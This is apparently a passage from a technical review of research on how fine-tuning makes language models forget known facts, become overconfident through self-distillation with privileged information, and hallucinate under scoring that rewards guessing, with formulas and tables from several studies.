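The attention-only model trained on the same Unknown answers as the first two. It learned the format, stored almost none of the new facts and kept the old ones. Other setups gave intermediate results. In one, the model could change only part of its feed-forward layers, and it learned 24% of the new facts and ended with 88% held-out accuracy. In the two larger models, training all of the attention layers still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one component of those layers. These results are good evidence that training on unknown answers does not by itself make a model fail on facts it knows. They do not show whether the attention-only model guessed more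 freely when it had no answer.

### Self-distillation as a brake

Freezing parts of a model is no help to a developer who wants it to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy as the teacher, and then trained on the full mixture with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta)\big].$$

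The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, averaged over the tokens in the training examples. The drop on held-out facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts.

Methods that limit changes to the weights, rather than to the output probabilities, did much worse. The best of them ended with 83.4% held-out accuracy, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation. In a related test, applying the penalty to just the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position was enough, whereas applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The penalty therefore seems to work by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

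The targets were the same with and without the penalty, and half of their claims were unknown to the model. How much a model forgets therefore depends at least as much on the training method as on knowledge distance.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the set of model-written answers from section 2. A second language model picked out the examples with factual content and wrote test questions about them. Compared with the highest accuracy in any run, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Overall, the self-distilled model's answers were about as good as those from ordinary fine-tuning, while those from attention-only training were somewhat worse.

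These differences are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test had only 229 questions and the highest accuracy came partway through the ordinary run. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, or about six questions, compared with the model before any training. Forgetting on realistic data was thus much milder than in the half-Unknown mixture, though a test this small cannot measure it precisely.

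### A million invented places

The experiments so far show that learning new facts causes the loss, but not how. Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. If the model learns to answer without knowledge, they reasoned, the damage should be similar whatever the new facts look like. If the model runs out of storage capacity, the damage should grow with the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the damage should depend on how similar they are.

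They used a single question, which country a place is in, and invented the places in two ways. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country at random and kept the wording of the question and the training procedure the same. They trained models on between a thousand and a million such facts, then tested them on real places that the original model knew.

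Every model learned all of its new facts. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every size. This is strong evidence against a simple shortage of room, because a million identifiers should take up at least as much room as a million names.

To see whether the degree of resemblance mattered, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before training, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They then trained the model on ten thousand facts of each kind.

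| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

In another set of runs with a million facts, each model learned either real countries, invented country names, or random labels as answers. The loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 for identifiers, whichever answers the model learned. A random label is a far less probable answer than the name of a real country, so text distance cannot explain this pattern.

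*MixSD* (2026) attributes forgetting to the distance between training targets and the model's own outputs, on the grounds that people and outside systems write targets to which the model assigns low probability. It proposes drawing the wording of the targets partly from the model's own distribution while keeping the new facts. But it also addresses losses in reasoning and instruction-following, which may have a different cause from the loss of single facts.

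### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of storage. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector by which the network represents it, and each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. A single matrix $W$ stores all the pairs, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x,$$

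where $f(x)$ is the stored answer. The network gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose that it now takes one training step, of size $\eta$, on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$. The score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ changes by

$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the lesson favours answer $y$. In it, $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current prediction. The second bracket is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. If the step raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 0.10 and the keys of Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7, it also raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.07. With an overlap of 0.1, Milan's score rises by only 0.01.

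One such step rarely changes an answer. Over many new facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel, but they leave a random disturbance that grows with their number. An old fact is lost when the disturbance exceeds its margin $m_h$, the lead of the right answer over the runner-up. Approximately,

$$P(x_h \text{ is lost}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{S_h}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle^2,$$

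where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting rises with the number of new facts and with their overlap, and falls with the margin. This would explain why MaybeKnown facts, which presumably have small margins, were lost more often.

The formula gives the right order within the table, but it fails if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. Random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45, so a million of them would bring $S_h$ to at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places cannot bring it above 10,000, because no squared similarity exceeds 1. The formula would then predict more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, while the ten thousand name-like places caused a loss of 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it has to be read that way to fit these results.

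A likely explanation is that much of the 0.45 is common to all keys and does little lasting harm. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied a small associative memory whose keys all shared one component. When the new answers came from only half of the vocabulary, that component shifted all the old facts together, and recall collapsed for those with answers in the other half. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, these shifts largely cancelled out and only gradual forgetting remained. Kaplan and colleagues spread their answers about evenly over the countries, so most of the damage should have come from overlap between particular names.

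### Overwriting and replay

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, reached a similar view from models they trained from scratch. They generated biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes, so they knew which facts a model had seen. When they fine-tuned a small transformer on new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

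The damage depended on the people being new, since further training on familiar people did not cause it. In a model whose training data covered some people often and others rarely, fine-tuning on the rarely covered people raised accuracy about them from around 50% to nearly 70%.

Zucchet and colleagues then looked for where in the model the damage occurred. Attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and a much simpler network with no attention, which learned to match random keys to values, showed the same collapse. They concluded that new facts corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers, which agrees with the results of freezing parts of the model.

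The studies agree less on timing. In the experiments with real facts, old knowledge declined as the model learned the new facts, whereas Zucchet and colleagues saw it collapse before the model had learned much about the new people. One possible reason is that Kaplan and colleagues kept 8,000 known facts in the training mixture, which may have protected the rest. Palit and colleagues offer another explanation, in which a fast shift affects all old facts together while individual facts erode slowly, and only the slow erosion destroys what the model has stored.

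The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old material into the new. In Zucchet and colleagues' work, replay helped the model recover some of its old knowledge and end with a smaller loss, but the early drop still occurred. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for continued pre-training, where a mixture with just 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of old knowledge. Replay sets that covered a wide range of facts worked better than narrower ones of about the same size.

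People who fine-tune open models usually lack the pre-training data, but they can use the model to generate replay text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a tiny transformer on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another. Ordinary training erased each earlier skill, but replaying the model's own outputs prevented the loss entirely. These were four simple skills, so the result may not fully carry over to thousands of separate facts, but it suggests that a model's own text can protect what it has already learned while it trains on other targets.

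### Less attention to the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a different mechanism for the same kind of error. They taught Qwen 2.5 the birth year, death year, university and field of study of invented people, and then fine-tuned it on questions about these attributes. When all the training answers for one attribute were new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for people it already knew fell by more than half. The same number of new facts did less damage if the training set also included answers for that attribute that the model already knew.

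As accuracy fell, the model attended less to the person's name when it produced the answer. Penalizing changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors. Training on a batch of known facts at the end also reduced them, even for attributes the batch did not cover, which restoring facts one at a time could not have done.

The damage also depended more on the wording of the questions than on their meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

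When a model attends less to the name, its answer depends less on whom the question is about and becomes close to a blind guess. This would explain how a habit learned on unknown facts could damage recall of known ones. However, Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed stable, and Kaplan and colleagues saw the full amount of forgetting when they trained only the feed-forward layers. Neither result rules out the mechanism, since attention can shift when its inputs change even if the weights of the attention layers do not. But both make it unlikely that changes in the attention layers are the main cause of the loss.

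### Questions that the model never could answer

The evidence for forgetting covers only errors on facts that the model used to get right, which is its main limit. It includes no questions that the model could not have answered even before training, such as where Ilse Varnholt taught. A model could keep all its old facts and still learn to invent answers to such questions. The invented-places experiment is therefore evidence against a guessing habit as the cause of lost facts, but not against Kang and colleagues' claim that targets determine what a model does when it has no answer.

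Forgetting also differs from dishonesty. A model that has come to place Milan in Greece however the question is worded is sincerely mistaken, like the model in section 1 that named Vienna. Accuracy scores alone don't show whether a wrong answer is such a mistake or a confident guess. Zucchet and colleagues did measure confidence, but on people absent from the model's training data. During pre-training, the model began making overconfident predictions about these people as soon as it learned facts about others, though it was less confident about them than about people in its training data. Some confident guessing can therefore arise before fine-tuning.

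The random identifiers raise a further doubt, because a question about "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks so unlike one about a real town that a model might learn to guess only on such codes. Dang and colleagues' finding that errors spread through similar wording makes this more plausible. The graded names do not settle the matter, because each replaced piece makes a name look less real as well as reducing its overlap with real cities. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because they were concerned that these might behave differently from real ones. They noted that in most real cases a model already knows of the subject and lacks only a particular fact about it. A more direct test would ask models trained on each kind of name about real places they never knew, and let them decline to answer.

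## The view that the harm comes from information only the target's author had

According to the forgetting account, the harm lies in the facts that a model stores. Another explanation, which builds on Gao's averaging argument from section 2, is that the harm comes from information that the target's author could see and the model cannot. If this explanation is right, a model can learn unjustified confidence even from a copy of itself, provided the copy could consult a reference book when it wrote the targets.

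### Taking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what can go wrong when a model imitates an expert who acts on information hidden from the model. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings that leave out this knowledge still predicts the expert well. It gives each box a 50% chance beforehand, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

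The trouble starts when the model has to choose for itself. It picks a box at random and then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $a$ the chosen box, the model reasons by

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta),$$

and becomes certain that it has found the prize. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is valid evidence only when whoever chose the box knew $\theta$. For a choice that the model made blindly, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, the correct belief is

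$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Gao's argument explains why a model that assigns a 50% probability to Graz as Varnholt's birthplace would state it without hedging. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that the guess can then make the rest of the answer more confident. In the training data, authors who wrote "Graz" had looked it up, so the model may then describe her schooldays there or, if the user asks, say that it is certain.

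Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, the best of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time. A model of this expert played 20 rounds without that knowledge. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run.

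The problem is small when the prompt contains most of what the expert knew, which fits Goldberg's exception for summaries of a text the user supplies. For other cases, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner make its own choice and then asking the informed expert what they would have done at that point. Fixed demonstrations can't provide those answers, because the expert made them without seeing the learner's choices.

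### Self-distillation with privileged information

A training method that became popular in 2026 has a similar structure, with the model as its own expert. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, describe it for mathematics:

1. The student, which is the model in training, reads a problem $x$ and writes an attempt $\hat y$.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, reads the problem, a worked solution $y^*$ and the attempt. It writes nothing itself, but at each position in the attempt it gives a probability for every possible next token.
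3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats with new problems.

In its basic form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big),$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution, $p_S$ the student's, and $|\hat y|$ the length of the attempt. Each step raises the tokens to which the teacher gives more probability than the student does, and lowers the rest. Suppose that the student gives the word "Wait" a probability of 10% at some point in its attempt. The teacher has read the solution and sees little reason to hesitate, so it gives "Wait" only 1%. The student then learns to hesitate less, although it will not have the solution in use.

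Section 3 described self-distillation as a way to limit change, but the teacher there had no extra information. The method here depends on the teacher having it. Some versions give the teacher an error message from a program or an example answer instead of a worked solution. Some also reverse the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, which affects what the student learns about confidence.

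*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this approach, in which the student writes the attempts, from one in which the student trains on answers written by the informed teacher. The teacher's answers can also be unlike the text the student would write. When the student writes the attempts, the text is its own, and the information gap affects training only through the teacher's probabilities.

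### Fewer words of doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing a solution changes the way a model writes. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model sometimes solved, and counted ten words that often mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model could see besides the problem | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
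|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Its own earlier answer, written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Part of the drop in uncertainty words from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from the shorter answers, but the rate also fell, from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to 5. The confident tone was justified, since the model was right 98% of the time when it had the full solution.

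To test how a model performs without the solution after learning this style, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in view. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead trained it on 800 correct answers it had written unaided, its accuracy was 51.0%. On MATH500, an easier test, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 65.5% with the first set of answers and to 90.9% with the second. The same model wrote both sets, and every answer was correct, so neither a stronger author nor false targets can explain the difference.

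The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words of doubt. The aided answers were about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, so the model may have failed because it learned to stop working too soon. Kim and colleagues tried to test the words directly by penalising the model for using any of the ten during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. But the answers also became shorter, and penalising a word like "check" may also make the model do less checking.

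They also found harm when the student wrote the attempts itself. Self-distillation with the full solution reduced the model's AIME24 accuracy by about 40% in relative terms. The drop was smaller when the solution left out the reasoning and larger when the teacher changed slowly with the student, probably because the teacher then became more confident as the student did.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* that discouraging words of doubt does not fully explain the harm. The informed teacher discouraged words such as "wait" and "but" both in a setup where training helped the student and in one where it hurt. When they removed or reduced the loss on these words, the student used them almost as often as before, and its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

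Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, looked beyond particular words and counted forks, positions where the model's reasoning could plausibly go in several directions. Fuller privileged information led to fewer forks in models trained to reason at length, but hardly changed the number in ordinary instruction-tuned models. This suggests that the harm depends on how much the model relied, before training, on exploring alternatives.

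### Why chemistry came out differently

In some subjects, answers that expressed less doubt were also more accurate. Kim and colleagues point to earlier results on science questions, tool use and programming, where self-distillation gave higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning, with much shorter answers and fewer words of doubt.

They explain the difference by task coverage, the range of problems the model has to handle. The chemistry data had 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions were of the same types. The programming data used the same 131 problems for training and testing. The mathematics data had 14,000 varied problems, and the tests used different ones. A model that repeatedly gets the same kinds of problem can stop expressing doubt because the method that worked before will probably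 work again.

To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly achieved high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning. But smaller training sets hurt performance more on problems outside the set. Training on few problems therefore did more to keep the harm from lost doubt out of the training scores than to prevent it.

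The experiment supports the explanation within mathematics, but it doesn't show that coverage accounts for the difference between mathematics and chemistry. The subjects also differ in how many steps a solution needs and how often a first idea turns out to be wrong.

### Stated confidence

Words such as "wait" in a model's reasoning are weak evidence of how sure it is of its final answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this confidence directly by having models end each answer with a number, such as "Confidence: 0.85". Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the model answers question $x$ correctly by itself, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's probability when it also sees the privileged information $z$. A calibrated student should state $\mu(x)$. The paper gives three reasons why the teacher is a poor guide to $\mu(x)$.

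**The student cannot know the teacher's chances.** If $z$ helps to predict whether an answer will be right, no function of $x$ alone can equal $\mu_T(x,z)$. Even the best estimate from the question leaves an average squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\big] > 0.$$

**The teacher's answers vary less.** If $z$ contains useful information about the answer $A$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_\theta(A \mid X, Z))\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[H(A \mid X)\big],$$

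where the entropy $H$ is a measure of how spread out the possible answers are. Zhang, Peng and colleagues argue that imitation makes the student's own distribution too narrow, an effect they call entropy collapse.

**The teacher succeeds more often.** Developers choose privileged information because it helps, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)\big] > 0.$$

A student that copies the teacher's confidence will therefore be too optimistic. On Kim and colleagues' 100 problems, the model was right 30% of the time on its own and 98% of the time when given the full solution. A student that learned to state 98% would be overconfident by 68 points.

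The argument for entropy collapse depends on the order of the distributions in the loss. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that with the teacher's distribution first, as in the formula above, the best student matches the teacher averaged over everything the teacher might have seen. This is the same average as Gao's, and it can make the student less certain. Zhang, Peng and colleagues put the student's distribution first.

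Varnholt's birthplace shows the difference. Suppose that the true answer is Graz in 50% of cases like hers, Vienna in 30% and Linz in 20%. The informed teacher gives 98% to the true town and 1% to each of the others. With the teacher's distribution first, the best student gives the towns almost their original probabilities, about 50%, 30% and 20%. In the opposite order, the best student follows

$$p(a) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_z P(z)\,\log p_T(a \mid z)\Big),$$

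which gives about 61%, 24% and 15%. The student now favours Graz more strongly, although it has learned nothing about Varnholt.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose faster

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested two forms of self-distillation, SDFT and SDPO. SDFT shows the teacher an example answer, while SDPO shows it feedback or an earlier successful attempt. They write that this training makes overconfidence worse, but their own results contradict that claim if overconfidence means average stated confidence minus accuracy. These are the figures for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on science questions:

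| Training | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 31.0% | 58.7 points |
| SDFT | 97.2% | 49.1% | 48.1 points |
| SDPO | 93.5% | 80.6% | 12.9 points |

Stated confidence rose in both cases, but accuracy rose more. The gap between them also shrank in the other six comparisons, which covered tool use and a second model, though sometimes by less than a point. The models were still badly overconfident, but most of that overconfidence existed before this training.

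Stated confidence can become less useful even when the gap shrinks. After SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence averaged 99.6%. The chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, mainly because so many answers had the same score. A user could no longer tell from the number which answers to check. For the second model on the same task, however, that chance rose from 35% to 50%.

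The experiments also compared SDPO with ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no informed teacher. Calibration error, the average mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, was lower after SDPO than after ordinary reinforcement learning in three of four comparisons. A model can therefore be just as overconfident without learning from a teacher that saw the answer, so these experiments do not show that the information gap is the cause.

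The remedy that Zhang, Peng and colleagues propose treats the answer and the confidence separately. For each training question, the student writes several answers without help, and a program checks how many are correct:

$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Eight answers are usually enough. If three are right, the training text says "Confidence: 0.375", whatever the teacher would have said. The same number replaces the confidence score in the material that the teacher sees, which was originally close to 1. The student still learns how to answer from the informed teacher.

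With this change to SDFT, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on tool use fell from 99.6% to 69.9%, while its accuracy was slightly higher, at 70.6% instead of 67.6%. Its confidence went from 32 points above its accuracy to 0.7 points below. On science questions the change overcorrected, leaving confidence 11.8 points below accuracy, but accuracy again stayed about the same. A model can therefore learn from an informed author without copying that author's confidence.

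The teacher's material includes the original score, which suggests a simpler cause of the high confidence. A teacher that reads "Confidence: 1.0" in an example is likely to repeat it. A teacher that knows the solution could in principle give a wrong attempt a low score, which would teach the student caution, but it may also overlook the mistake. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, showed models a worked solution and asked whether partial attempts were correct so far. The models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that already contained an error, although they could usually reach a correct solution when continuing from those attempts.

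### Which information helps

Robert and Qader take from robotics the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will observe in use. A car with a camera can learn from a teacher that is given the exact position of every other car, because the camera shows roughly where they are. Weihs and colleagues' four-door example (section 2) does not meet this condition, because nothing the student could observe revealed which door gave the reward.

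Robert and Qader use this rule to rank kinds of privileged information by risk. They rank the bare final answer as the most dangerous, followed by worked solutions, then plans, hints and comments on particular errors. They describe the ranking as only partly supported. The best evidence for it comes from *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared several kinds. Robert and Qader report that students scored 59.5 on an exam benchmark when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra, and 71.3 when it saw hints about the steps. But the teacher was a stronger model, so these results may not carry over to a model that teaches itself.

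Zhang, Chow and colleagues tested self-distillation more directly. For each of 5,319 mathematics problems, they prepared six kinds of reference material that all had the same final answer, and they trained a small Qwen model with each kind. They also trained it with no reference and with the answer to a different problem.

| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
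| No reference | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.7 points |
| Final answer only | 13 | 2.4 points |
| Central idea | 76 | 2.2 points |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.8 points |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.5 points |
| Full reasoning | 4,916 | 2.4 points |

Most of the gain appeared without any reference, and the small differences between kinds of reference do not follow the ranking. Training could help without a reference because the teacher used long reasoning while the student answered directly. Qiu and Agarwal found the same pattern in larger models. In their tests without long reasoning, students whose teacher had seen only the problem outscored students whose teacher had also seen the solution by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion.

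How the student answered mattered more than the reference. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues had the student write long reasoning during training, the same references that had helped before now lowered its accuracy. This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' finding that the models at risk are those that reason at length, although the new setup also changed how much of each attempt the teacher scored.

For agents, which act over many steps in a simulated household or an app, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) found that complete records of a successful attempt generally worked better than short hints. Their paper, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared 16 kinds of information. The best kinds lowered the probability of the student's actual mistakes more than the probability of its other steps. Adding the expert's reasoning to the record worsened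 the performance of a model that already reasoned at length. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also found that adding reasoning to a full solution moved the teacher further from the student but lowered the student's accuracy.

A large gap can also leave the student neither better nor worse. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a student that writes ten random binary digits and succeeds only if all ten are the same, which happens about 0.2% of the time. The teacher can see the last digit of the student's finished attempt and would repeat it ten times, so it would always succeed. But the earlier digits don't help predict the last one, so the teacher's targets average out to 50% for each digit, which is the probability the student already gives it.

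### From mathematics to facts

A student model may be able to solve a mathematics problem without seeing the solution, but it cannot deduce Varnholt's birthplace. By the rule from robotics, training on factual answers written with an encyclopedia open should therefore be riskier than training on mathematics answers written by a teacher who had the worked solution. This is an inference, since none of the experiments in this section trained models to recall facts about obscure people.

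Kim and colleagues warn that suppressing doubt may produce wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. They measured words and exam scores but did not check whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. A model that writes "wait" less often could still express uncertainty at the end. Zhang, Peng and colleagues did check stated confidence, but on questions where training also made the models more accurate. Biographies may be different, because training on one person's life does not help a model recall another's. If training raised confidence there without improving accuracy, the gap between the two would grow.

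The closest factual evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that training on biographies written with the help of a search made a model less accurate (section 1). Those biographies probably also contained more facts that the model did not know, so the result cannot separate the effect of the information gap from that of knowledge distance. A cleaner test would use answers like the one in section 1, where an editor consults three encyclopedias and then writes only that Varnholt studied mosses. If training on many such answers made a model more overconfident than training on the same facts written without help, the author's information would be harmful even when it added no new facts to the answers.

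*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports an error that is close to a false statement learned from an informed teacher. After self-distillation, students that saw only a mathematics question sometimes referred to "the given solution", which only the teacher had seen. This is what we would expect from Gao's argument. But the error concerns the contents of the prompt, and a model that makes it might still be careful about facts such as birthplaces.

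## The view that rewards for guessing matter more than the source of the targets

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues focus on how developers score a model's answers rather than on the source of its training targets. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They argue that pre-training produces these falsehoods for statistical reasons, even when the training text contains no mistakes, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

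### Errors from error-free text

The argument about pre-training compares producing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the (correct) training text and half are random errors. A language model can take this test by a simple rule: it accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

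$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability of the accepted statements under the model with their total probability in the training text.

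Suppose a model has never seen Varnholt's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but also rejects the true date, which makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{test}} = 1/2$. Since it accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

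Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A well-fitted model must therefore make errors about facts that follow no pattern. The number of errors depends on how often such facts appear in the text. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

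A finished assistant can avoid these errors. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a very poor model of ordinary text. Post-training does not have to make a model imitate ordinary text, so Kalai and colleagues need a separate explanation for why the errors persist afterward.

### What a wrong answer should cost

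Their explanation is about scoring. Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and takes off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - \frac{t}{1-t}\,(1-p) \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

from answering. This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that gives Graz a 50% chance of being Varnholt's birthplace would expect $0.5 - 3 \times 0.5 = -1$ from naming it, so it should say that it doesn't know. If it were 80% sure, it would expect 0.2 and should answer.

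Without a penalty, $t$ is zero and the expected score is $p$, so even a guess with a 20% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine had this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its scale may still put "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false claims.

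"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that extra tests for hallucination probably wouldn't help much, because a model that always guesses would still outscore an otherwise identical but more honest one on all the main tests. It proposes instead that existing tests penalize wrong answers and state in each question how confident a model should be before answering. A model could then adjust its caution to the stated threshold, whereas with an unstated penalty it has to use one level of caution for every question.

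This correctly explains how to maximise a score, but a test affects a model only if developers train for it or use it to choose between versions. In reinforcement learning, the score directly affects how the model is trained. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

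### Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples

In this training, the model writes all of the text it learns from, so text distance is close to zero. A common algorithm called GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares them. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

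Suppose a model's four answers about Varnholt's birthplace are Graz (the right answer), Vienna, Linz and "I don't know". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The reward for "I don't know" is below the mean, so training makes that answer less probable, just like the two wrong ones. If no answer in the group is right, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. This reward can therefore lower the probability of "I don't know" but never raise it. So training a model entirely on its own samples can still make it less honest.

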